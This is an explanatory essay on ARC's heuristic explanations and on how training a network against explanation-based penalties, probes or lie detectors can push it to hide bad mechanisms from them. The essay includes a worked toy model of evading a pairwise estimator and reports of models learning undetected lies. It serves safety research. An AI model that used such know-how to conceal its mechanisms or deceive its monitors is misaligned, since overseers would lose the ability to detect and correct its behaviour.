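# Obfuscation pressure when models are trained against explanation-based objectives

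## What is a learned explanation of a neural network, and how is it scored?

Obfuscation pressure can arise when developers train a neural network on a measurement of its own inner workings that is meant to predict or flag bad behaviour. If a better reading lowers the training loss, training can improve the reading either by making the network behave better or by changing the mechanism behind the bad behaviour so that the measurement no longer detects it. In the second case, the network still misbehaves but the measurement shows no problem. Developers may be tempted to take this risk because a tool that finds a fault is an obvious thing to train against.

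A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The weights determine how an input, such as a sentence or an image, becomes an output, and the largest language models have trillions of them. Training starts with random weights and a loss, a number that is high when the network does its task badly. Gradient descent works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. The usual way to get the loss is to run a batch of samples through the network and average their losses, as Wu, Lecomte and colleagues note in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026).

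This procedure produces weights that work but no explanation of why they work. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) gives an example. GPT-5.6, a language model from OpenAI, can solve a large share of mathematics problems generated from a simple distribution. Running the model shows how large that share is, but nobody can predict it by analysing the weights. Paul Christiano directs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on closing this gap and has produced much of the theory of learned explanations.

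A learned explanation, as the Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses the term, is a formal object that a search process fits to a network, much as gradient descent fits the network to its task. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) allows explanations to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm uses the explanation to compute numbers such as the network's accuracy or its chance of doing something catastrophic.

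### Guesses that an argument can correct

The algorithm that reads the explanation is a heuristic estimator. It takes a formally defined quantity Y and an argument π, and returns a best guess at Y, written G(Y | π), without requiring a proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) introduced the idea by comparison with a proof checker, which accepts a valid proof and otherwise reaches no conclusion. A heuristic estimator always returns a number, even without an argument, and later arguments can revise it.

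The default estimate comes from the presumption of independence. If nothing is known to connect two events A and B, the estimator treats them as independent, so P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B). For example, the estimator might be asked how many pairs of consecutive numbers below one million are both prime. A random number in that range is prime with a probability of roughly 1/ln(1,000,000), or about 1 in 14. Multiplying gives a probability of about 1 in 190 that both are prime, or some 5,200 pairs. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, and 2 is the only even prime, so adding this argument reduces the estimate to a single pair, 2 and 3. The same multiplication gives 5,200 pairs for primes that differ by 2, but in that case the known corrections raise the estimate by only about 30%.

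The first guess contains no sign of the mistake. By the same reasoning, the estimator would assign probability 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of consecutive integers that are both prime. As Christiano, Neyman and Xu point out, the probabilities account for chance but not for a connection that someone has overlooked.

An estimator can also receive arguments one at a time. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, use the example of summing the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, the estimate for each is 4.5, so the guess for the sum is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the guess to 90.5. A proof that the digit for √102 is 4 lowers it back to 90, and after all twenty proofs the guess is 78, the exact value. The first proof therefore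 moved the guess away from the exact value, even though it was valid. Under the paper's criterion, a good estimator cannot predict its own errors from the arguments it already has, or in symbols G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0.

No one has written down a general estimator of this kind. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues listed six properties it should have, including that estimates add up properly and that they respect proofs, but they knew of no candidate with all six. Proofs would be safer than guesses where they are available, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not expect them for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains that a proof has to bound every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that make no difference, and the slack in those bounds accumulates. A heuristic argument, by contrast, leaves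 out any interaction that has not been pointed out.

### What makes one argument better than another

For a network, Y is typically an average over inputs, such as how often the answer is right, and π is a list of structural facts about the weights. Some way of grading π is needed before any search for a good one can start. ARC's best-developed grade is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how surprising a fact about the network remains once the argument is on the table:

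total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation increases with every free choice in the argument and every check that happened to come out right. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the fact still looks after the explanation. The score penalizes both, because a bare list of the network's answers would get a perfect score if only the second counted, and an empty explanation would if only the first did.

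The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. Successive arguments for why this happens score as follows.

| What the argument points out | Surprise of the explanation (bits) | Surprise given the explanation (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
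| The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three times in four | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Once the last observation is added, the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half, and "something or its negation" is always true. The step before it added fifteen bits and brought an improvement of less than a tenth of a bit, but the final step depends on those fifteen bits. A search that evaluated each step by its immediate gain could easily have discarded them.

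Surprise accounting also gives a rule for when to stop looking for a better explanation. If the total surprise matches the amount of optimisation that produced the fact, there is no reason to expect a better one. For a network that has only memorised some facts, a lookup table may be the best explanation, in which case it is sufficient.

An argument-finder uses this grade as the objective of a search. In the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) outline, it starts with a generic argument with blanks, and gradient descent fills the blanks to minimise total surprise. For the circuit, each blank is whether a pair of gates is the same or different. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes this as a search problem with an easily computed objective, though the search itself may still take too much compute.

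The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants the argument-finder to run in parallel with the model's own training. Training builds structure into the weights gradually, so an argument-finder that runs alongside it can record each piece as it appears. Finished weights may be much harder to read, and they may contain a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that someone has planted for a particular input to trigger. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* adds that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer of the finished code learns anything beyond its inputs and outputs. If weights could end up scrambled like this, only a record of how they formed would help.

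In this arrangement, gradient descent adjusts the model's weights to lower the task loss, and adjusts the numbers that fill the blanks in the argument to lower total surprise. The explanation is detached as long as no gradient from the argument's score reaches the weights.

### Rare failures and tampered cameras

ARC has two uses in mind for a good argument. One is to estimate how often a model will do something very rare and very bad. Suppose developers have a catastrophe detector, a program that outputs 1 for a catastrophic action and 0 for any other. They want its average output over the inputs the model will receive. If the true average is 10⁻¹⁸, they would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see one catastrophic action.

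An argument can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. The Alignment Research Center gives an example, which it calls simplistic, in which the detector outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and the structure of the model shows that they are independent. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸, and measuring them separately takes only about three million samples. But if some mechanism in the network makes the three conditions occur together and π omits it, the true rate can be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

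The other use is mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags an output that arises for a different internal reason than the one that explains normal outputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces it with the example of a diamond in a vault. (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out internally.) Several cameras film the diamond, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. Its developers fit an argument π to the model's predictions on a set of trusted cases, in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is there. If the model contains something like a simulation of physics, π might explain those predictions by light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

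In a new case, the model again predicts a picture of an undisturbed diamond, but this time a robber will tamper with the cameras or swap the diamond for a replica between two frames of video. Checking the output is useless because the predicted picture is the same as before. However, the old explanation no longer accounts for the picture, because the light no longer comes from one stable object, and that mismatch is the reason to flag the case.

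Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for strange inputs, mechanistic anomaly detection flags an input that the model handles in an unusual way, even if the input looks normal. In the general version, f is a property of the model's output, D is the trusted data, and x* is a new input. The method must determine how much of the difference between f(x*) and the average of f on D has the same causes as the variation of f within D.

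ARC has sketched a test that uses a threshold ε, set higher than the fraction of the trusted data that might contain unnoticed tampering. The test flags a new case as suspect if any part of π explains at least 1 − ε of the normal pattern by itself but fails to explain the new case. This rule is cautious, so it can raise false alarms. If nobody tried to rob the vault in the trusted cases, then a defence that foils a robber is, like tampering, an unfamiliar reason for the diamond to be on camera, and the test may flag it too.

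One proposed fix adds a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, and looks for the point where the causes of the two readings meet. They meet at "the diamond is safe" if a clever defence protected the diamond, but not if a robber tampered with both sensors. ARC set this idea aside until it has a better account of how to divide an effect among its reasons.

The same scheme would apply to a model that behaves well during training because it is being tested, then behaves badly once it is in use. The hope is that its good outputs in training and its bad outputs later would come from different mechanisms.

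### The matching sampling principle

In ARC's earlier picture, each behaviour of interest needed its own argument, and the argument-finder had to determine which facts were worth examining. The 2026 formulation mostly removes these requirements. It proposes a family of estimators G_m(Y | π), where m is the amount of computation the estimator may use. For a quantity with no structure behind it, such as the average output of a random network, π can be empty. For a trained model with a trillion weights, a single π of roughly a trillion parameters should be enough for any typical question about the model, though a very specific question may need extra advice. π leaves out patternless detail, and the estimator recovers as much of it as m allows.

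How accurate should such an estimator be? ARC's standard since 2025 is the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as random sampling. In the version from *Competing with sampling*, every architecture M has an estimator, and every setting θ of its weights has an argument π of at most about the same size as θ. Given π, the estimator runs in about the time that 1/ε² runs of the network would take, and its error satisfies

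E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

Here x is a random input and c is a randomly chosen question about the network. The right-hand side is the squared error expected from averaging 1/ε² random samples. The question c varies because π could contain the answer if there were only one number to estimate. Another version of the principle also requires that a process running alongside training can find π in about the time training takes.

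The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Suppose an argument gives an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, and the estimator then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator keeps the estimate of 0 for the other inputs until it is given a reason to expect 1 there too, so it returns 100/2ⁿ. The difference matters because a model that behaves well whenever it is tested could mislead a sampling method, which assumes that the model behaves the same way elsewhere.

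### What ARC can and cannot explain so far

The best support for the principle comes from wide random multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit in one layer is connected to every unit in the next. Wu and colleagues estimate the average output of such a network without running any inputs through it. Their method, cumulant propagation, describes the activity in each layer by its means, its covariances, and higher-order terms that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. It computes each layer's statistics from the weights and the previous layer's statistics, continuing until it reaches the output.

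For networks of fixed depth and large width n, at high enough precision, this method takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. In experiments at width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four, but the most elaborate version fell behind with eight. The method did well on rare events. Using as much compute as about 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%, in a range where sampling does worse than guessing zero. ARC has partnered with the platform AIcrowd on a public contest to improve these estimates.

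Random weights contain no learned structure, so π is empty in all of these results. They are good evidence that estimators can work, but they provide hardly any evidence about arguments.

Explaining trained networks has gone much less well. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of tiny trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The most closely studied ones find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For a network with 10 weights, ARC's researchers produced an explanation that takes about 40 bits and predicts an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. They believe they more or less understand a network with 32 weights. The next one they studied seriously has 432 weights and gets 95.3% of sequences right. They worked out what several of its units compute and built a better network by hand on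 the same principle, but they could not turn this into an estimate of the original's accuracy that competes with sampling. ARC would consider such an estimate a major breakthrough.

These analyses were largely manual, but ARC ultimately needs an algorithm that scales. This may be why Christiano's assessment later in the year is harsher. In the comments under *Returning to ARC*, he writes that ARC cannot yet succeed "even for the simplest networks". In the post itself, he gives about a 10% chance of reaching the most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes the work obsolete.

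Mechanistic anomaly detection is even further off, and the vault example only illustrates what a solution should do. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it tries to understand why models get low loss.

### Optimising the model against the estimate

If it had a working estimator, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would monitor training to detect structure as it enters the model, convert that structure into advice for the estimator, estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower that estimate. This is attractive because ordinary training can only correct failures that appear in samples, and a catastrophe with odds of one in a billion may never appear. Christiano makes the related point that a loss based on behaviour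 cannot distinguish a well-behaved model from one that imitates good behaviour throughout training, whereas a loss based on mechanisms might.

Wu and colleagues have tried a small version of this. Their estimates are differentiable, so gradient descent can use them directly. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by minimising an estimated loss, which worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. Their guarantees cover only random networks, and a network stops being random once training begins, so optimising on the estimate moved the weights away from the region where it was known to be good. They suggest that this may explain the lower efficiency.

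With a real model the optimisation would add a term to the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × explanation objective

The explanation objective is any score computed from the argument and the model. Here it is the estimated rate of catastrophe, with its weight set by λ, and the added term is called an explanation penalty. One reader of *Returning to ARC* asked why a model that games its behavioural tests would not also learn to game the explanation. Christiano replied that ARC would have to analyse any such method against an adversarial model that is trying to get a low loss.

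In the example of the detector with three conditions, suppose a mechanism in the network makes the conditions correlated, π describes that mechanism, and the estimate is correctly one in a million. Gradient descent can lower the estimate to 10⁻¹⁸ by removing the mechanism or by rebuilding it in a form that the argument-finder fails to detect. In the second case, the estimator falls back on the presumption of independence, while catastrophes stay as frequent as before. Both changes reduce the penalty by the same amount, and it is an open question which one training tends to produce.

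## How can an explanation penalty reward what the argument-finder cannot describe?

The explanation objective, E(θ, π), depends on the model's weights θ as well as on the argument π. The model trains on the joint loss

L(θ, π) = L_task(θ) + λE(θ, π)

while the argument-finder adjusts π to lower a score of its own, such as total surprise. In the simplest schedule the two take turns. The finder improves π for the current weights, then gradient descent moves θ one step with π frozen, then the finder goes again.

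### What reaches the weights

Freezing π looks as if it should keep the explanation out of the model's training, but it doesn't. The estimator computes its number from the weights, and π only determines which features of them enter the calculation. A change in θ therefore changes E even when π stays exactly as it was. The chain rule separates the two effects:

dE/dθ = ∂E/∂θ + (∂E/∂π)(dπ/dθ)

The product on the right measures how changing the weights would change the finder's next argument, and through it the score. Freezing π removes that product and leaves ∂E/∂θ, the gradient that moves the weights towards a better score.

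One estimator that Christiano and colleagues describe takes as its argument a list of pairs of internal quantities whose correlation is worth tracking. It computes each listed correlation from the calculation and sets every unlisted one to zero. Suppose the list contains the pair (a, b), and the penalty rises with their correlation. The list is frozen, but the correlation depends on the weights, so gradient descent can lower the penalty by making a and b less correlated. An unlisted pair (a, c) always contributes zero, so it produces no gradient. The model can correlate a with c as strongly as the task rewards without changing the penalty. This is a blind spot, meaning a difference between mechanisms that changes behaviour but not the explanation objective.

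Detaching the explanation requires a stop-gradient, an instruction in training software that passes a number forward but treats it as a constant when computing derivatives. The stop-gradient must apply to θ inside E, giving E(sg(θ), π). The value of E is unchanged and the finder can still use it to improve π, but the weights receive no gradient from E. Applying the stop-gradient to π instead gives the frozen argument again.

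Freezing π removes one incentive when the finder and the model minimise different things. In that case, the product that freezing deletes would reward weights that steer the finder towards a worse argument. With π frozen, the model's update favours only weights that lower E under the current argument, though a finder that searches harder as the model changes can remove that advantage. If the finder and the model minimise the same E, ∂E/∂π is zero at the finder's optimum, so the deleted product was zero anyway.

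A forum post, *toy model of activation obfuscation*, gives a small example of the joint loss. It trains a network of twelve small blocks to learn 32 features, together with a linear probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the network's activations at layer 2. The network's loss is its task error plus λ times the probe's score, so a feature that the probe can read at that layer raises the network's loss. The probe learns in parallel, but the gradient of its score still flows back through the activations into the network. The penalty misses any encoding that a linear probe cannot read. According to the post, a nonlinear probe would still detect the feature, because the network's own decoding step is essentially a nonlinear probe.

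Developers can also use the score without differentiating it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output y and receives a number, and training makes outputs with high numbers more likely. If the number is the task reward r(y) minus λE, each sample moves the weights in proportion to

(r(y) − λE) · ∇_θ log p_θ(y)

where p_θ(y) is the probability that the model gave to y. E enters as a plain number. The exact gradient of the expected score also contains ∂E/∂θ, and the reward version drops it.

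Training finds a hidden mechanism faster by backpropagating through E than by using E in a reward. Backpropagation gives every weight a direction that improves E's reading, even if no output so far has shown the improvement. A reward can only rank outputs that the model has produced, so a version of the bad behaviour that E misses has to turn up by chance before training can reinforce it. In both cases, the best-scoring outcome is behaviour that the task rewards and E misses. *No, detached linear probes won't save us* makes this argument about probes, and adds that a language model's activations depend on what it has already written, so reinforcing certain outputs changes the activations too.

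It also matters which model's activations are used to compute the score. Goodfire, an interpretability company, runs its reward probes on a frozen copy of the model instead of the model in training. The score then depends only on the text, so the model can improve it by changing its wording but not by changing its own activations. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) also used a detector that ran on the original model's activations, and some of their models learned to write lies that it missed.

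| Arrangement | What E contributes to the update of θ |
|---|---|
| E in the loss, gradient also runs through the finder | ∂E/∂θ, plus the effect of θ on the next argument |
| E in the loss, π frozen | ∂E/∂θ |
| E as a reward, read from the model in training | No gradient through E, but low-scoring outputs become more likely |
| E as a reward, read from a frozen copy | The same, with a score that depends on the output alone |
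| Stop-gradient on θ, and E used nowhere else in training | Nothing |

### When the finder's mistakes help the model

So far E could be any score. What it measures makes a large difference to the incentives.

Suppose E, the measure of explanation quality, is total surprise. The finder lowers E by describing the model better, and the model lowers it by becoming easier to describe, so neither is rewarded when the other fails. If anything, this objective discourages obfuscation, because surprise stays high when π cannot account for a common behaviour.

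The weakness is rare behaviour, which contributes very little to the total. For example, the catastrophe detector's three conditions occur together on one input in a million, but an argument that omits the connection between them gives a rate of 10⁻¹⁸. In a sample of a million inputs with one such event, the event adds about 60 bits of surprise under the wrong estimate and about 20 under the right one. The right estimate also adds about 1.4 bits across all the other inputs, so including the connection saves about 38 bits. If describing the mechanism takes more than 38 bits, the best-scoring argument leaves it out. If the event never occurs in the sample, describing the mechanism only makes the score worse.

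A model could therefore have excellent explanation quality and still contain an unexplained mechanism that could cause a catastrophe. The penalty does very little about a mechanism this rare, but it has not rewarded the model for hiding anything.

*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) gives a harmless example of this kind of training. It adds a loss for the quality of a small image classifier's "reasons" to the usual loss and backpropagates through both. The classifier kept its accuracy above 99% and became more robust to adversarial attacks, which the added loss did not target. A different version of the loss improved the faithfulness and correctness of the explanations even more, but did not improve robustness. So a better explanation score does not guarantee the property that made explanations attractive, even when the model and its explanations improve together.

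Penalising a model for a high anomaly score or estimated rate of bad behaviour puts its training objective in conflict with the finder's. When the finder discovers a mechanism behind the bad behaviour, the estimate and the model's loss both rise, so the model does better with a mechanism the finder misses, which lets it keep the task reward and avoid the penalty.

Christiano's comments under *Returning to ARC* describe an estimate of this kind, the probability that investigating some incident would turn up something terrible. He expects it to spike when a model starts trying to take over. That would make it extremely useful as an alarm, but penalizing it would reward anything that keeps the estimate from spiking.

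Similarly, in the vault example, a model penalized for its anomaly score could reduce the penalty by using the same internal steps to make predictions about tampered cameras as it uses for an undisturbed diamond. The old argument would then appear to cover both.

The conflict also makes underestimates matter more than overestimates. Even if an estimator's errors average to zero over randomly sampled networks, training on the estimate moves towards weights where it is low, and some of those estimates are low only because they are wrong. Overestimates raise the penalty, so training moves away from them.

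For this reason, a default assumption that works well in mathematics is less safe here. Christiano and colleagues warn that an estimator can do reliably worse than a naive guess if an adversary picks its arguments, because it doesn't account for how they were selected. With an explanation penalty, the search for arguments may be fair, but the selection acts on the weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center, draws a similar distinction between a model and its training data. Gradient descent has heavily optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, but nothing has optimised the parameters of nature that way. Nothing has optimised the primes to mislead number theorists either, so the assumption is safer in mathematics.

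### Three flags and a shortcut

A very small example is enough to work this out exactly. It starts from the problem of finding how often three events all happen together, given how each pair is related. Christiano and colleagues use this problem to illustrate what they see as the largest difficulty in formalising heuristic arguments.

Suppose a model has three internal flags, a, b and c. Each equals +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, so each averages 0. Let E[·] denote an average over inputs. Every pair of flags has the same correlation, ρ = E[ab] = E[ac] = E[bc], and the average product of all three is m = E[abc]. A shortcut fires when all three flags are +1. The developers want to remove the shortcut, but it earns one unit of task reward each time it fires.

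The expression (1 + a)(1 + b)(1 + c)/8 equals 1 when all the flags are +1 and 0 otherwise, so its average is the rate at which the shortcut fires. Multiplying it out gives

true rate = (1 + 3ρ + m)/8

The estimator tracks the pairwise correlations and nothing of higher order. Following the rule that untracked relationships count as zero, it sets m to 0:

reported rate = (1 + 3ρ)/8

Training then minimises −(true rate) + λ(reported rate).

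The values of ρ and m are limited because none of the eight patterns of the three flags can have a negative probability. This requires |m| ≤ 1 + 3ρ and |m| ≤ 1 − ρ, which together enclose a region with four corners. The loss is linear in ρ and m, so its minimum is always at a corner.

| Corner (ρ, m) | Behaviour of the flags | True rate | Reported rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | All three always agree | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 + λ/2 |
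| (0, 1) | An even number are −1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | −1/4 + λ/8 |
| (0, −1) | An odd number are −1 | 0 | 1/8 | λ/8 |
| (−1/3, 0) | The three never all agree | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When λ is below 2/3, the penalty is too weak to matter. The flags always agree, and the shortcut fires on half of all inputs, exactly as reported. When λ is above 2, training removes the shortcut, and both rates are 0.

Between 2/3 and 2, the minimum is at (0, 1). The product of the three flags is then always +1, so c = a × b. Any two flags look like independent coin tosses, but together they determine the third. The estimator finds no correlation in any pair, so it estimates that the shortcut fires on 1/8 of inputs, the rate for three fair coins, when it actually fires on 1/4.

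If a developer raised λ from 0 to 1, the reported rate of bad behaviour would fall by three-quarters, but the true rate would fall by only half. Checking the estimator beforehand would not reveal this discrepancy, because the estimator is exactly right on the unpenalised model.

The corner (0, −1) is the opposite error, a false alarm in which the estimator outputs 1/8 even though the shortcut never fires. It is just as possible as (0, 1), but no positive λ makes it the minimum.

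If the estimator also tracks m, the reported rate equals the true rate, and the loss becomes (λ − 1) × (true rate). The middle regime disappears: the shortcut fires half the time below λ = 1 and never above it. For λ between 2/3 and 1, the incomplete estimator therefore leads to less bad behaviour than the complete one (a rate of 1/4 instead of 1/2), although the rate it reports is wrong. For λ between 1 and 2, the incomplete estimator still leaves a rate of 1/4, while the complete one brings it to zero.

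The penalty encourages the model to hide only indirectly, by reducing the benefit of raising ρ. The derivative of the loss is 3(λ − 1)/8 with respect to ρ and −1/8 with respect to m. The incentive to raise m therefore comes entirely from the task reward and is the same at every λ, including zero. Without a penalty, m stays at 0 only because raising ρ reduces the loss three times as much as raising m by the same amount, and the limit m ≤ 1 − ρ makes the two compete. At λ = 2/3, the two benefits are equal, and above that, training gives up pairwise correlation to get three-way correlation.

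The penalty discourages the methods that the argument-finder can describe, while the task still rewards the result those methods produce. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports a similar effect in written reasoning, the text that a model produces before its answer. Task reward alone obscured that text in two of three environments, and adding a reward from a monitor made it more obscure in all three.

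The factor of two in this example is small because there are only three flags. Suppose instead that there are nineteen, and that all of them are +1 on one input in twenty, while a random nine are +1 on every other input. Each flag still averages 0 and each pair is still uncorrelated, so an estimator that tracks only pairs estimates that the shortcut fires on 1 input in 524,288, the rate for nineteen coin tosses. It actually fires on 1 input in 20, about 26,000 times as often as estimated.

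Increasing the penalty also helps much less here. With three flags, λ above 2 was enough because the hidden mechanism still incurred a penalty on the default rate of 1/8. With nineteen, the default rate is so close to zero that λ would have to exceed 26,000 for the penalty to outweigh the shortcut's benefit. Any small reading on harmless behaviour would then swamp the task loss. The default rate also tends to be tiny for catastrophes, where developers most want an estimate.

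Tracking triples as well would catch the original three-flag trick, but not every higher-order trick. Christiano and colleagues note that even the joint distributions of every five out of six variables do not determine the relationship among all six. An estimator would need 524,287 numbers to track every combination of nineteen flags, so π has to specify the few that matter.

The example also illustrates a requirement in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an Alignment Research Center post. The post rejects checking a model for deception one neuron at a time, because deception depends on how the parts interact. It requires pieces that are individually harmless and also unable to coordinate. At (0, 1), each flag passes inspection alone, and so does each pair.

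### When the pressure appears

Obfuscation pressure arises only when the argument-finder has a blind spot, the task still rewards the behaviour, training can reach a hidden mechanism, and the disadvantage of hiding is smaller than the penalty it avoids. If any of these conditions is missing, the three-flag model either keeps the visible shortcut or stops using it.

The estimator in this example has a blind spot because it was built to ignore m, but real blind spots can arise without being built in. Christiano and colleagues found one, without any training, by considering fifteen balls that all start on the left half of a frictionless pool table. An estimate that treats the balls as independent predicts that the excess on the left will decay exponentially. But if all fifteen happen to be moving almost straight up and down the table, they never collide and never leave the left half. After a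 long enough time, this rare arrangement accounts for most of the remaining excess, and the estimate omits it completely.

In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) studied explanations of image classifiers and similar models. They proved that for any classifier there is another with the same behaviour on the data and arbitrarily different explanation maps. The proof shows that such blind spots exist, but not that ordinary training would find them.

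Worse, some estimators can give a negative estimate for a quantity that can't be negative. In another example from Christiano and colleagues, X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. X and Y have a correlation of 0.9, as do Y and Z, but the correlation between X and Z is not tracked. Setting it to zero gives an estimate of −1.2 for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)². An explanation penalty that used such an estimate would become a bonus, which the model would receive only because a correlation was left out. Cutting the estimate off at zero removes the bonus, but the gradient below the cut-off is also zero, so the model could get worse for a while without increasing the penalty.

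The example also assumes a task reward of one unit each time the shortcut fires. If that reward is zero, any positive λ leads straight to (−1/3, 0), where the shortcut never fires. The blind spot remains, but the model gets no reward for using it.

Cundy and Gleave deliberately built the same assumption into their experiment. Their scheme gives a reward of 1 for a truthful answer, −1 for a lie that the detector catches, and 2 for a lie that it misses. These rewards represent labellers who prefer a pleasing falsehood unless something alerts them to it. If the detector catches a fraction t of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns 2 − 3t on average, which beats honesty only when t is below one-third. A model that can learn which lies the detector misses earns 2 for each, whatever t is. That probably explains why one of their training methods produced mostly deceptive models even when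 the detector caught well over half of the lies in the data.

The minimisation in the example assumes that training can reach every feasible pair of ρ and m, but a real training run only reaches weights that its updates can find. If the part of the network that produces the flags could not coordinate three of them at once, m would stay at 0, the reported rate would stay correct, and the shortcut would disappear at λ = 1 despite the blind spot. When a score is used as a reward, reachability also depends on exploration. Cundy and Gleave saw much less deception when the model learned from ready-made pairs of responses than when it learned from its own attempts, which gave it direct feedback on which lies went undetected.

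The example calculates how much task reward the model loses by hiding, but assumes its other quantities. In moving from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the model gives up 1/4 of a unit of task reward and avoids 3λ/8 of penalty, so hiding beats the visible shortcut once λ passes 2/3. This assumes that hiding has no other drawbacks. Suppose the three-way arrangement also takes up capacity, which lowers task performance by k units at m = 1 and proportionally less at smaller m. Hiding then wins for λ between (2 + 8k)/3 and 2 − 8k. That range is about 0.83 to 1.5 at k = 1/16, and it disappears at k = 1/8.

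Developers can deliberately penalise a model for drifting away from the outputs of a reference model, a technique known as KL regularisation. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, strengthening this penalty brought deception down towards zero when the detector caught around 70% of lies. The penalty also limits how much the model can learn, and they doubt that frontier developers, who have been using ever weaker versions, would accept one that strong.

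A model trained against a probe may need to change very little to hide from it. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* considers adding a probe's output to the loss to discourage reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The behaviour probably depends on circuits all over the model, but the probe reads a single direction in the model's activations. Gradient descent takes a long time to change large circuits but can easily rotate one representation slightly, so the post expects the rotation. This assumes that the probe keeps reading the old direction. If the probe is retrained after each rotation, the model has to change the representation again. After training models against probes, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) recovered high detection accuracy just by retraining the probes.

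## Can the argument-finder keep up with the model it explains?

Retraining a probe takes little compute because there is only one direction to relearn. An argument that covers a whole model could need as much updating as the model itself. If the argument-finder falls behind, π describes an earlier version of the model and misses any mechanism that training has added since. It therefore matters how much compute it takes to find an explanation compared with finding the behaviour.

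### An update to match each update

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the problem into three steps: define what counts as an explanation, find explanations for important behaviours, and check whether a particular output arises for the reason an explanation gives. Christiano considered the second step the main technical risk because he had no simple story for why it should be feasible, though he did have an argument based on size.

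Suppose an explanation never needs more parameters than the model it explains. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so an argument for why it associates "happy" with "smile" would need at most that many. If developers had found the model by trying random weights, finding the argument by the same method would take no longer, since there would be no more possible arguments than possible models.

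Real training changes the weights gradually, so we need to show that the finder can keep up at each step. A simple case is a local search that tries small random changes to the weights and keeps the ones that lower the loss. At step N, the finder has a good argument π for the current weights, and then the search changes them. If π needs a change no larger than the change in the weights, the finder can look for it in the same way, using about as much compute. It then has a good argument at step N + 1. Gradient descent is harder to analyse, but Christiano thinks an argument that works for local search could very plausibly be extended to it.

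An explanation can be larger than the thing it explains. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down. But a correlation between cells might exist only because of one particular pattern of 250 cells, which could take more bits to describe than the rules do.

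A search can still find such patterns. If the grid starts at random, gliders (five-cell patterns that travel diagonally) sometimes appear by chance, and they can only produce a large correlation if they appear often. So a finder that examines as many random cells as the simulation does will find gliders just as quickly. This search takes less compute than running the model once, and the finder doesn't have to learn this part of the explanation during training.

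Christiano therefore conjectured that finding an explanation takes no more compute than finding and running the model. He called this plausible but had neither a proof nor a clear counterexample.

The case that worried him most comes from number theory. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers the Fermat test, which checks whether a number n is prime. The test picks a random number a below n and passes n if aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes whichever a is picked, and so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. Carmichael numbers pass for a different reason, which involves a series of lucky cancellations.

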